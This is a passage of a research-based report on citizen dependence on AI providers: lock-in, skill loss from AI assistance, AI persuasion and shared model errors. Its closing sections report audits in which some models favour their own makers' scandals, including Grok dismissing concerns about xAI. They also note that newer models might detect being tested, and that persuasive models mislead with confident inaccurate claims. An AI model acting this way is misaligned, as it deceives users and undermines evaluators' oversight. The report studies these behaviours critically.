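Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from real contracts. The mechanism still matters for citizens' checks because whether a provider can be replaced, the last step of a check, affects whether anyone takes the first step of examining its work. For example, a council that could never replace its billing company has little reason to pay someone to examine the bills.

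### What ties users to a provider

Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, lists several switching costs in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), and Marciniak adds the costs of changing how an organisation works. Together they describe four ties:

- **History:** past conversations, and the personalisation built on them, do not move easily between providers.
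- **Integrations:** organisations connect an assistant to their other software, and write prompts and tests around the behaviour of one model.
- **Permissions:** tools that act for a user need passwords and access rules, which someone has to set up again for a new provider.
- **Staff habits:** employees learn one system, and their employer adapts its workflows and security procedures to it.

A newsroom could have all four ties, but for a resident who asks a chatbot about her water bill, only the first is likely to matter, and losing it might take up an evening of her time.

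Losing a skill makes it harder to stop using AI, but not necessarily harder to change providers. A campaign group that can no longer file a records request without AI can still use another provider's chatbot.

### Personal agents

In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, Max von Thun argues that people can switch fairly easily between language models but will find it much harder to leave a personal agent, which acts for its user instead of only answering questions. An agent builds a detailed picture of its user's preferences and works through her email, calendar, bank and social media accounts. It may also have partnerships with the companies she buys from. A new agent would lack that picture and those connections.

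He also expects large technology companies to use their existing products to win this market. Google bundles Gemini with Search and Android, Meta bundles its Muse agent with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft bundles Copilot with Office. Gemini's growth fits this account, since The Decoder attributes it largely to promotion on Android phones. It also shows that a company with strong distribution can break a competitor's lead, as happened to ChatGPT.

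Von Thun directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly. His article is an opinion piece without data on how often people leave agents, and he acknowledges that the market is still competitive. Some of the ties he describes may be weaker than they look. Giving a new agent access to a calendar can take a few minutes, and an agent that can operate a user's accounts might do much of the work of switching to a rival. What the old agent has learned about the user's preferences is harder to replace, especially if the old provider will not hand it over.

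The most valuable thing an AI agent holds for a citizens' group may be information about people. An organiser who switched providers after an agent had handled two years of messages with the eastern and western districts would lose a record of who can be persuaded, and by whom.

### Evidence that users can leave

ChatGPT's loss of 20 percentage points in a year doesn't prove that people can leave, because a provider's share can fall without anyone leaving if the market is growing and newcomers choose its rivals. Taboga's estimates for OpenRouter show this happening. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64 percent of the platform's traffic in January 2025, 62 percent in January 2026 and 23 percent in July 2026. Their weekly traffic still grew nearly fortyfold over those eighteen months, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models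 process.

Some customers do leave. Taboga reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Many ordinary users leave too. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reports that six-month retention of new users on Claude's website rose from 25 to 45 percent, so more than half still left within six months. The rise could mean that Claude has become harder to leave, or simply that people like it more.

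Price gaps give users a reason to switch providers. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI's o1-preview cost $60. By July 2026, OpenAI's more advanced GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30. But prices for the best models have not all fallen. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $15 in January 2025, and its Claude Fable 5 cost $50 in July 2026.

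Customers do not always choose the cheaper model. In a study that Taboga cites, covering May to September 2025, closed models handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens at an average price of $1.86 per million. Open models cost $0.23 per million and reached about 90 percent of the closed models' performance. Taboga thinks customers paid more for reliability and integration, and to avoid the cost of switching. The later fall in the closed models' share suggests that these advantages were not enough to keep many workloads, although he warns that the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

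Routing software can also make it easier to switch providers. It sits between a customer's own programs and several providers' models, so the customer can change models without rebuilding everything. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson (2026) expects such software to weaken lock-in over time by helping customers use several providers at once, but expects lock-in to persist where a product depends on one model's special features or has been customised around it. The paper measures neither effect. An individual can do something similar by keeping accounts with two chatbots and asking both about the same contract, which is easy and could also reveal a slant in one of them.

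### Open-weight models

Open-weight models give users another way to leave a provider, because a developer cannot take back copies that others already hold. In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3 in July 2026 and said it would publish the model's weights. At its release, Kimi K3 ranked third on a widely used index of model performance.

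Konstantinos Komaitis argues in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet* (2026) that the internet's open technical standards always left people a way to exit, whereas AI deepens dependency. He accepts that open-source models and models people run locally can give users more control, but calls them exceptions. They are no longer exceptions on OpenRouter, where Akimitsu found that Chinese open-weight models alone drew about 66 percent of activity in July 2026. Komaitis's description fits consumer chatbots better, because closed systems get most of the visits.

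Published weights are also only part of a working service. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, and its developer, Moonshot AI, had to pause new subscriptions when demand exceeded its computing capacity. As Taboga explains, a public authority may also need guarantees about security and data handling, and a company it can hold liable. Downloaded weights provide none of these. But a law clinic or a newspaper can pay one of several competing hosts to run the model, and switch to another host of the same model if the price rises.

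### What the law requires

Existing law makes leaving somewhat easier, but it covers personal data better than it covers the working relationship with an assistant. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a machine-readable copy of personal data they have provided to a company, and to have it sent directly to another company where technically feasible. The right applies to AI assistants when they process personal data with the user's consent or under a contract with the user. It does not oblige a rival to use the data, and regulators' guidance excludes what a company has inferred about a person. The right therefore largely fails to cover what an agent has learned about its user, which is the form of lock-in that most concerns von Thun.

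The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further by requiring very large platforms to offer continuous data portability and certain kinds of interoperability, meaning that rivals' products must be able to work with theirs. The Act's list of covered services includes virtual assistants, but the duties bind a company only for services that the European Commission has formally designated, so popularity alone does not bring a chatbot under them. In Britain, regulation based on older categories of service can also reach AI. In an example from Cen and colleagues' data, the competition authority designated Google as having strategic market status in search in October 2025, and the designation covers the AI-written answers in its search results.

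In the United States, portability rights come mostly from state privacy laws such as California's. Federal merger guidelines presume harm when a merger adds more than 100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration and leaves the market above 1,800. That presumption could count against a merger between two leading chatbot companies. It does not apply to a provider that grew by attracting users, and it does not help those users leave. Akimitsu notes that merger review also cannot create a second company that makes lithography machines.

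Financial firms have additional protection. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) explains that AI supporting a financial service in the EU falls under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires testing, incident reporting and oversight of outside suppliers. Britain can designate critical suppliers to its financial system, and commentators expect these to include AI companies. Such rules help banks keep working when a supplier fails, but they do not cover a newspaper or a tenants' union that might depend on the same model. Shelby also warns that rules designed for outages can miss a model that keeps answering on time while its answers get worse.

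Von Thun wants lawmakers to require interoperability between agents, stop large companies from favouring their own agents, and oblige agents to act in their users' interests. Besanson proposes that providers give independent applications the same quality of service as their own products and disclose how they route requests. This could protect a civic group if its tool for reading contracts runs on a model from a company that sells a competing tool.

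In Burnat and Davidson's example, easier switching removes only part of the harm, but adding strong independent audits cuts the probability of harm to zero. The audits work even when customers cannot leave, because the vendor faces penalties for what the auditors find. Once the audits are in place, the customer stops monitoring altogether. This arrangement would be safe for citizens only as long as someone outside the company could check the auditors.

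## Experiments on whether AI assistance weakens people's own skills

Someone who can no longer do a task without AI depends on AI, even if she can switch providers quickly. To test whether using AI weakens people's skills, researchers have given an assistant to randomly chosen people and then tested everyone without it. After a short period with AI, people often do somewhat worse at mathematics, reading or programming, though not in every study or with every kind of assistant. In most experiments on political learning, people learn about as much from a chatbot as from a search engine. All these experiments measure what individuals know or can solve, but citizens need more than individual knowledge and problem-solving to campaign against, for example, a water contract.

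### Fraction problems with GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. The first 12 grew steadily harder, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar while solving them. The model already had each problem and its solution, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Correct answers earned no extra money, and people could skip any problem.

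The people who had lost the AI solved 57 percent of the last three problems and skipped 20 percent, while the control group solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent. But the two groups were no longer comparable. Liu and colleagues had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to ensure that everyone left could do basic fractions, but people in the AI group who couldn't do them could still pass by copying. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. In the worst case, where everyone dropped would have solved none of the last three problems, both groups would have averaged about 55 percent.

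Liu and colleagues acknowledge the flaw, and they fixed it in a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers used those scores to decide whom to drop, which removed about 12 percent of the AI group and 13 percent of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and took it away before the test, so that both groups lost help. The gap shrank to 71 percent against 77 percent, still more than chance would readily explain. The difference in skipping was small enough to be chance.

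The third experiment used practice questions for the reading section of the SAT, an American college admissions test. Each question gave two short texts and asked how the writer of the second would respond to the first. The AI group had access to GPT-5 for five questions, then answered three without it, and again did worse. Two of those three questions were about bus lanes and library fines, issues a city council might debate.

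| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second experiment is the most reliable of the three, and its effect is small. Each person had three test problems, so a gap of six points means about one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. One of those problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared during practice. People who had worked it out themselves may have remembered it better, so part of the gap may reflect memory of that problem rather than skill with fractions in general.

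Skipped problems counted as wrong, and in each experiment the increase in skipping was about half as large as the fall in correct answers. Some people in the AI group may have been able to solve problems they skipped. People are also unlikely to forget how fractions work in ten minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people think a task should take, so working alone feels slower, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. They didn't test either explanation.

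When citizens try to check power, giving up can matter as much as lacking the skill. A resident who stops reading the water contract at page 20 misses the clause on page 212, even if she would have understood it. But her higher bill gives her a reason to keep reading, while the people in these experiments had nothing to gain by persisting.

### People who asked for answers

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61 percent who said they had mainly got answers from it solved 65 percent of the test problems. The 27 percent who said they had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, and the 12 percent who said they hadn't used it solved 89 percent. The control group solved 77 percent.

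People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so these results don't establish that copying answers does the damage or that asking for hints is safe. The 37 people who chose not to use it practised without AI, just as the control group did, yet they scored 12 points higher. The AI can hardly have caused that difference, so it must come from the kind of people they were or, in such a small group, from chance. Self-selection could also explain some of the low scores among people who asked for answers. The groups had similar scores on the pretest, but its three easy problems are a weak measure of how people cope with hard ones.

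### Tutors that withhold the answer

To test whether the form of help matters, Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned high-school mathematics students to practise with unrestricted GPT-4, with a version that acted as a tutor and supported them in doing the work, or without AI (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). According to Trattner's *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), students with unrestricted access scored higher in practice but did worse than the control group when they later worked alone. The tutor largely removed this harm, although Liu and colleagues more cautiously describe the reduction as partial.

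This is better evidence than the hint users' scores, and it supports Yao's distinction between a scaffold and a tool that completes the work. Two other studies that Trattner and Wu's team cite found that the form of help mattered. In one, an AI system recommended exercises, and people made better decisions on their own immediately afterwards if its explanations had contrasted the options instead of justifying only one. In the other, on chess, the effect depended on whether the AI told players what to move or only drew their attention to something on the board.

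Shen and Tamkin (2026) had programmers learn an unfamiliar software library and gave only some of them an AI assistant. Those with AI showed less mastery of the library afterwards. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, report that the weaknesses included understanding the concepts, reading code and finding errors in it. Programmers need these skills to check code written by AI, so losing them would make the AI's mistakes harder to notice. Shen and Tamkin also observed ways of using the assistant that preserved learning, but, as with the hint users, the programmers chose these for themselves. Liu and colleagues note that Shen and Tamkin's sample was small.

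Wu and colleagues ran an experiment with logic puzzles, in which people had to put six objects into the only order that satisfied five rules. The 124 participants, all with university degrees, solved puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes with or without help, and then alone again. The help was a simulated AI that revealed the correct place of one object per request. A correct puzzle earned one point, minus 0.1 points per request for some people and 0.18 for others.

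In the final phase, the three groups were equally accurate, but the group with cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had AI and 87 for those with expensive help. Nearly everyone improved during the experiment, so the slower group probably learned less than the others but didn't lose any skill it started with.

Wu and colleagues put more weight on a different comparison, in which people who had asked for help performed worse afterwards than people who hadn't. This again compares people who made different choices. Of the 82 people with access to the AI, 33 never used it. After adjusting for initial ability, the team found no link between the number of requests and improvement, but did find that people who spent more of their time working alone before asking improved more. Each extra minute of independent work was associated with about 1.5 percent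 higher accuracy and 2.5 percent faster solving. Wu and colleagues describe this as an association. Persistent people might learn more with any tool.

In a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues, AI helped people in a task that required a series of decisions under changing conditions. When participants continued without it, the researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor a lasting benefit. The result can't exclude a small loss, but it is evidence against the idea that people get worse at whatever they do with AI.

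Wu and colleagues recommend assistants that ask users for a first attempt, delay their help or give only part of the solution. Liu and colleagues doubt that such features will help much, because quick answers remain tempting. A residents' association could adopt such an assistant for reading council papers, but its members could still easily use an ordinary chatbot instead. A provider that made its assistant less convenient might also lose users to a rival. Competition protects users from a single provider's slant, but it could therefore discourage designs that preserve skill.

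### Learning about politics from a chatbot

Solving fractions and logic puzzles is very different from examining a water contract. Experiments on public issues are closer, but most test what people learned about a subject rather than whether they became better or worse at learning.

Melumad and Yun compared AI summaries with ordinary web search in online and laboratory studies with 10,462 participants. *Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who used AI came away with shallower knowledge. The advice they then wrote was also shallower, they had put less of themselves into it, and other people were less likely to adopt it. The last finding is the most relevant to citizens' checks on power, because a resident who has only skimmed an AI summary of a contract may know the main facts and still fail to convince her neighbours.

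Yu and colleagues looked for a similar effect on debated topics and didn't find one. They randomly gave 194 people either a search engine or a chatbot and assigned them one of four questions to research, such as whether to ban bottled water or make students wear uniforms. Before and after their research, people listed arguments for and against and explained their own view. Search users added an average of 2.58 new arguments and chatbot users added 2.77. For reasoning, search users' explanations scored 2.85 out of 4 and chatbot users' scored 2.82. Chatbot users spent longer on the research, about eight minutes compared with five and a half for search users.

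The two results conflict less than they seem to. Yu and colleagues designed their study to detect a moderate difference and could easily have missed a small one. Their topics were old and familiar, so many participants probably already knew the main arguments. They also didn't measure whether other people found the explanations convincing, which is where Melumad and Yun found part of the difference.

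In studies of factual knowledge, people mostly learn about as much from chatbots as from search engines. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, asked 1,147 people in the UK to research issues such as immigration and climate change using either a chatbot or internet search. Belief in true statements rose, and belief in false ones fell, by almost the same amount in each group. The chatbot users took about 18 minutes and the search users about 20. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, ran two experiments on US crime rates and vaccine safety that also included a group with no help. ChatGPT users learned more than the people without help and about as much as Google users, and they understood the material they had researched somewhat better than Google users did.

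These experiments tested people in the same session, but Ash, Galletta and Opocher, in *BallotBot*, contacted their participants again later. Before the November 2024 election, the researchers gave 1,463 California voters either the official guide to a ballot measure or a chatbot that answered from the guide's text. While participants could consult these sources, the chatbot users got 89 percent of the harder questions right, compared with 76 percent for the guide readers. The chatbot users were also about half as likely as the guide readers to be very sure of a wrong answer to those questions.

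About a week later, 1,169 of the voters took another quiz without access to the chatbot or the guide. The chatbot users had done better while they could consult it, but now the two groups scored the same. A language model also graded their written reasons for how they intended to vote, and the grades showed no difference in quality between the groups. Both quizzes covered the same ballot measure, so Ash and colleagues would have had to test people on a new one to find out whether they had become worse at reading ballot measures.

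In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) analysed 397 conversations in which 152 people discussed policy in the United States or India with a chatbot. The chatbot had instructions to ask questions and take the learning slowly. People who already felt able to understand politics, and those whose messages showed reflection, tended to learn more in longer conversations. Other people gained little from talking for longer.

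When a larger share of the chatbot's replies was explanation, people became more confident but did not gain more knowledge. This would be a problem at the judging stage of a check, because a confident resident has less reason to read the contract herself. But the study had no group without AI, and Furniturewala and colleagues describe their findings as associations. People who feel able to understand politics might also learn more from sources that don't involve AI, such as books.

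### From test scores to civic skill

Whether these results point to weaker citizenship depends first on whether small effects add up. Most of the AI sessions lasted minutes, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards, so they don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. They cite a randomised study by Barcaui (2025), which found that undergraduates who had used AI for coursework retained less of the material.

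Longer studies provide weaker evidence about cause. Trattner describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues (2026) in which people's accuracy on new items, tested right after AI use, fell from week to week. The study had no comparison group without AI, so the decline might have other causes, such as boredom. Strömberg and colleagues (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months and estimated that their homework marks rose after they started using AI, while their closed-book exam marks fell. The students chose when to start, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how they would have done otherwise. A before-and-after study of endoscopists who worked with AI has the same weakness.

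Even a lasting loss of skill in individuals might not weaken a group that needs only one member to succeed. In a simple illustration, five volunteers work independently on a campaign, and each one's chance of completing her part is a solve rate from the second fraction experiment, either 77 or 71 percent. If the campaign needs only one of them to succeed, for example in finding a clause in a long document, its chance is above 99 percent at either rate. If it needs all five, because each must win over a different street, its chance falls from 27 to 18 percent. This suggests that a small, widespread loss of skill would do more damage to people's ability to act together than to their ability to notice problems.

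The experiments provide the least evidence about how AI affects people's ability to act together. No participant had to chair a meeting, settle a quarrel between two districts or keep asking for a document after an official refused to release it. Melumad and Yun's result on advice is the closest, but it covers only written advice and leaves out the long argument that usually precedes a joint demand. People learn civic skills over years and with other people, so experiments in which online participants work alone for about 15 minutes provide little evidence of how AI would change that learning.

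Testing people without AI may also measure a skill they no longer need, such as navigating by the stars. This test is appropriate, though, when a provider withdraws a tool or raises its price, or when citizens want to check the provider's own power.

### An experiment that would test civic skill

Trattner has designed an experiment on one part of civic skill, judging whether a claim is true. Participants are split into four groups. The first group sees the AI's verdict immediately. The second sees the evidence and must give its own judgement before the AI reveals its verdict. The third checks claims without AI, and the fourth spends the time on something unrelated. After a delay, everyone judges new claims without AI. Trattner defines the epistemic transfer effect as the difference between two groups' average scores on this later test.

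Whether AI appears to help or harm people's skills can depend on the comparison group. Suppose the people who saw the AI's verdict straight away later judge 65 percent of new claims correctly, those who practised without AI 70 percent, and those who did something unrelated 60 percent. People would then have learned something from using AI, but less than from the practice it replaced. To show that anyone had got worse, the researchers would also need a comparable test from before the experiment.

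Researchers could extend this design to a whole campaign. They would recruit existing groups, such as residents' associations, and assign each group as a whole to one of four conditions, because members work together and would share any tool they had. For six months, some groups would handle their council papers, records requests and meetings with an ordinary AI assistant, and others would use one that prompts users to try a task themselves before it helps. A third set would get a human adviser and no AI, and a fourth would carry on as before.

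A month after the assistants had gone, every association would take part in the same exercise, knowing that it was one. They would receive a long mock contract with an unfair clause deep inside it. Actors would play officials who refuse the first request for information, and outsiders who gain a little from the clause would play the part of the western districts. The researchers would record:

- whether anyone finds the clause, and how long it takes;
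- how well members explain what is wrong with it;
- how many of them carry on after the refusal;
- whether the association agrees on a demand;
- how many outsiders it persuades to sign.

In a second exercise, the associations would have an AI assistant again, but its summary would leave out the unfair clause for a randomly chosen half of them. This would show whether people can still catch a provider's omission after months of relying on its tool.

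Such a study would have to be large. The gap in Liu and colleagues' second experiment was 0.2 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread). Researchers need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of that size. Members of the same association resemble one another, so each additional member adds less information than a stranger would. With ten members per association and a correlation of 0.1 between their scores, researchers would need about 745 people, or 75 associations, in each of the four conditions, for a total of 300 associations and 3,000 people. Even then, an outcome measured for the whole association, such as how long it takes to agree on a demand, would provide only 75 observations per condition, so the study would probably miss any difference much smaller than half a standard deviation.

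## Experiments on whether AI advisers sway political judgement

Voters who have kept their civic skills can still all make the same mistake if they trust the same AI model. Experiments show that a conversation with AI can change political opinions, though most of the effect fades within months. A few audits have found that some models' answers are more favorable to their own makers than to other companies.

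### One adviser or several

The Condorcet jury theorem, a result about majority voting, helps explain why the number of advisers matters. Suppose the city holds a referendum on cancelling the water contract, and everyone agrees that it should cancel if the contract breaks the city's purchasing rules. Suppose also that each voter has a 60 percent chance of judging correctly whether the contract breaks the rules, and that voters make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right about 98 percent of the time with 101 voters, and almost always with 12,000.

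Now suppose every voter follows the same AI adviser, which is right 80 percent of the time. Each voter is more likely to be right than before, but the majority is right only 80 percent of the time, because all the voters are wrong whenever the adviser is. If the voters split equally among three such advisers whose errors are independent, the majority is right when at least two advisers are. The chance of that is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6 percent. With five advisers it is 94.2 percent.

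If only a share π of voters follow the single adviser, the others can outvote its errors. When the adviser is wrong, the share of correct votes is 0.6(1 − π), which is more than half if π is below one in six. In a city of 12,000 voters, 2,000 followers of a wrong adviser would be just enough for a tie, since about 6,000 of the other 10,000 would vote correctly and 4,000 would not.

*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) gives the general threshold as Δp/(1 + Δp), where Δp is how much likelier voters are to choose the right option than the wrong one. If voters are right 60 percent of the time, Δp is 0.2 and the threshold is one in six. If they lost some skill and were right only 55 percent of the time, the threshold would fall to one in eleven, so skill loss would make a shared adviser's errors more dangerous. The dependence could also be hard to detect. Karge shows that when the adviser is only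 as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π², where π is the share of voters who follow the adviser. If one voter in six follows it, the correlation is less than 0.03.

Rival advisers make a big difference if they avoid the error. ChatGPT had 56.6 percent of chatbot visits in October 2026. If that share of followers followed a wrong adviser and the rest followed correct ones, the majority would stay right until about 60 percent of all voters were followers. If the rivals made the same mistake, the threshold would fall back to one in six voters.

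These figures depend on several assumptions:

- **The question has a right answer.** Many political disputes are about values, and the theorem doesn't apply to them.
- **Voters judge independently.** People already share newspapers, parties and neighbours, so a real electorate without AI is less reliable than the one in the example.
- **Voters do better than a coin toss.** If a misleading contract left each voter only 45 percent likely to be right, a large majority would almost always be wrong. An adviser that was right 80 percent of the time would then help, as long as more than one voter in eleven followed it.
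- **The adviser tells everyone the same thing.** If a chatbot's errors varied from user to user, they would partly cancel out.

### How far a conversation moves opinions

Real people move only part of the way towards an adviser's answer, whereas the calculation assumes that followers adopt it completely. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, usually for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, without being told which. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

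The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points compared with the control group. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, even though they had helped to choose the topics, had researched them in advance and could win cash bonuses. Randomly recruited members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points.

The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human speed and length, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing errors. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had made things up. In a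 dispute over a water contract, a long, confident list of false claims might therefore persuade residents about as well as a list of true ones.

People often object that laboratory effects fade, and these mostly did. When the team surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, a model raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

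The remaining 1.9 points are on a scale of agreement, so they don't mean that 1.9 percent of votes changed. The fading of the effect gives voters little protection if they ask a chatbot for advice the night before a referendum. People may also consult the same chatbot every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

A bigger difference from everyday use, such as asking a chatbot to explain a contract, is that the researchers told the models to persuade. Two prominent studies from 2025 also examined deliberate persuasion. Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* that conversations with AI can shift voters' preferences, and an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science* found that supplying information was the most effective strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary conversations with chatbots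 can shift political views too, but their own experiments don't measure by how much.

Their results are more directly relevant to campaigns that use AI. If both sides of the water referendum had equal access to the same model and used it to write to voters, its developer could still favour one side by deciding which positions the model would argue for.

### Whether people discount a slanted adviser

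People may resist advice from a source they distrust. To test this, He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots from the same OpenAI model. One used left-leaning news sources and was instructed to express left-leaning principles, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. In the first experiment, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, checked four with each chatbot, and then rated them again. In the second, 293 people each chose one chatbot and used it for all eight headlines.

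Trust in a true headline rose by about one point when a chatbot called it true and fell by about one point when the chatbot wrongly called it false. Trust in a false headline fell by about 0.8 points when the chatbot called it false. When the chatbot wrongly called a false headline true, trust rose by 0.45 points in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second.

Most people recognised which way the chatbots leaned, but this made little difference. In the first experiment, people gained less trust in a true headline that was politically distant from them if they also saw the chatbot as politically distant. The study by He and colleagues found no such effect for false headlines. Distrust of AI in general may not help much either, since a study cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

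The experiment had no later follow-up and no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, but repetition alone can hardly explain why ratings moved toward the verdict. Following these chatbots was also fairly sensible, because they consulted fact-checking sites and judged between 80 and 91 percent of headlines correctly. People might learn to ignore a chatbot that was often wrong, especially if they could discover its mistakes.

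When people could choose a chatbot, 88.8 percent of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64.2 percent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. A market with several slanted advisers would be less likely to mislead everyone at once than a market with only one, but it might give two groups different accounts of the same abuse of power and so make it harder for them to resist together.

### Accuracy on civic questions

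An accurate adviser can improve people's judgement. In the BallotBot experiment, voters answered more hard questions correctly with a chatbot that drew on the official guide than with the guide itself. General-purpose assistants have a harder task because they must first find the right source.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, tested ten AI models that could search the web on 4,097 questions about public services and rules in the United States, Canada and Australia. Each question had eight options, one or more of them correct, and an answer counted only if it included every correct option and no others. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 78.28 percent correctly. Five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.67 percent on a sample of 150 of the questions, compared with 77.33 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

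This comparison shows that careful people can beat the models tested, but it doesn't show that a typical resident would. Five people are a very small sample, and few residents have unlimited time to look up a rule about water charges. The limits on the models' searches may also have worsened their results. Developers have since released stronger models, so the best assistants may now do better.

The models did worst on local matters, averaging 56.7 percent accuracy on local questions and 65.6 percent on federal ones. Liu, Zhong and colleagues attribute about 72 percent of all errors to problems with finding the source. These problems could be worse for an obscure document such as a city's water contract. They also report that New York City's own chatbot wrongly told small business owners that they could fire employees who reported harassment.

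### Whether rival models make the same mistakes

Asking a second model helps less if it tends to make the same errors as the first. If the three advisers in the referendum gave one shared answer half the time and judged independently the other half, the majority would be right 84.8 percent of the time, compared with 89.6 percent if they always judged independently.

There is good evidence that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined cases where two models were both wrong. In a dataset of 349 models, every pair gave the same wrong answer more often than the 12.7 percent expected by chance. Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models. A resident who compares the two best chatbots may therefore get less of an independent check than she expects.

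The evidence on open-ended answers is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had 25 models answer each question 50 times and found that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight different models on average. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that this study used too weak a comparison, because it measured answers to one prompt against answers to different prompts, which are naturally less alike. It also challenges the study's best-known example, in which the models' metaphors about time fell into two main groups. A reproduction with 12 topics found more than two groups for every topic.

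Switching models still seems to add some variety. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), the average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models. But a metaphor about time is very different from a water contract, and similar wording does not necessarily mean that two models share a political slant. These studies do not show whether rival models would leave out the same contract clause.

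Agreement among AI advisers is also less reassuring when they share errors. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give a formula for how far to trust a unanimous panel. If three independent advisers are each right 80 percent of the time, they are right 98.5 percent of the time when they all agree. If all three repeat one source, they always agree but are still right only 80 percent of the time. People may not allow for this difference. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, which argues for AI-supported deliberation, cite research showing that people treat related sources as independent.

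### Models that favour their makers

Hadshar's account of epistemic interference includes the possibility that AI advisers favour the companies that built them. Only a few audits address this, and they measure what models write, not whether it changes readers' minds.

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other AI models then rated how favourable each reply was. The researchers tested whether a company's models were more favourable about its own scandals than about other companies', after adjusting for how favourable each model was in general and how damaging each story was. A partiality score of zero means no special treatment, while a score of 1 would mean a model was always as favourable as possible about its own company and as unfavourable as possible about the others.

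| Company | Partiality score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The scores for xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI are too far above zero to be chance. In one example, the researchers showed xAI's Grok 4.3 a blog post about Grok consulting Elon Musk's posts before answering a question on Israel and Gaza. They asked how a user should change her behaviour towards xAI, and Grok replied that no changes were needed.

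The effects are small, except perhaps for xAI. The newest model from each of the four companies was the least partial, which Finke and Casper say could reflect real improvement, chance, or newer models detecting that they are being tested. The results for DeepSeek and Alibaba rest on relatively few stories.

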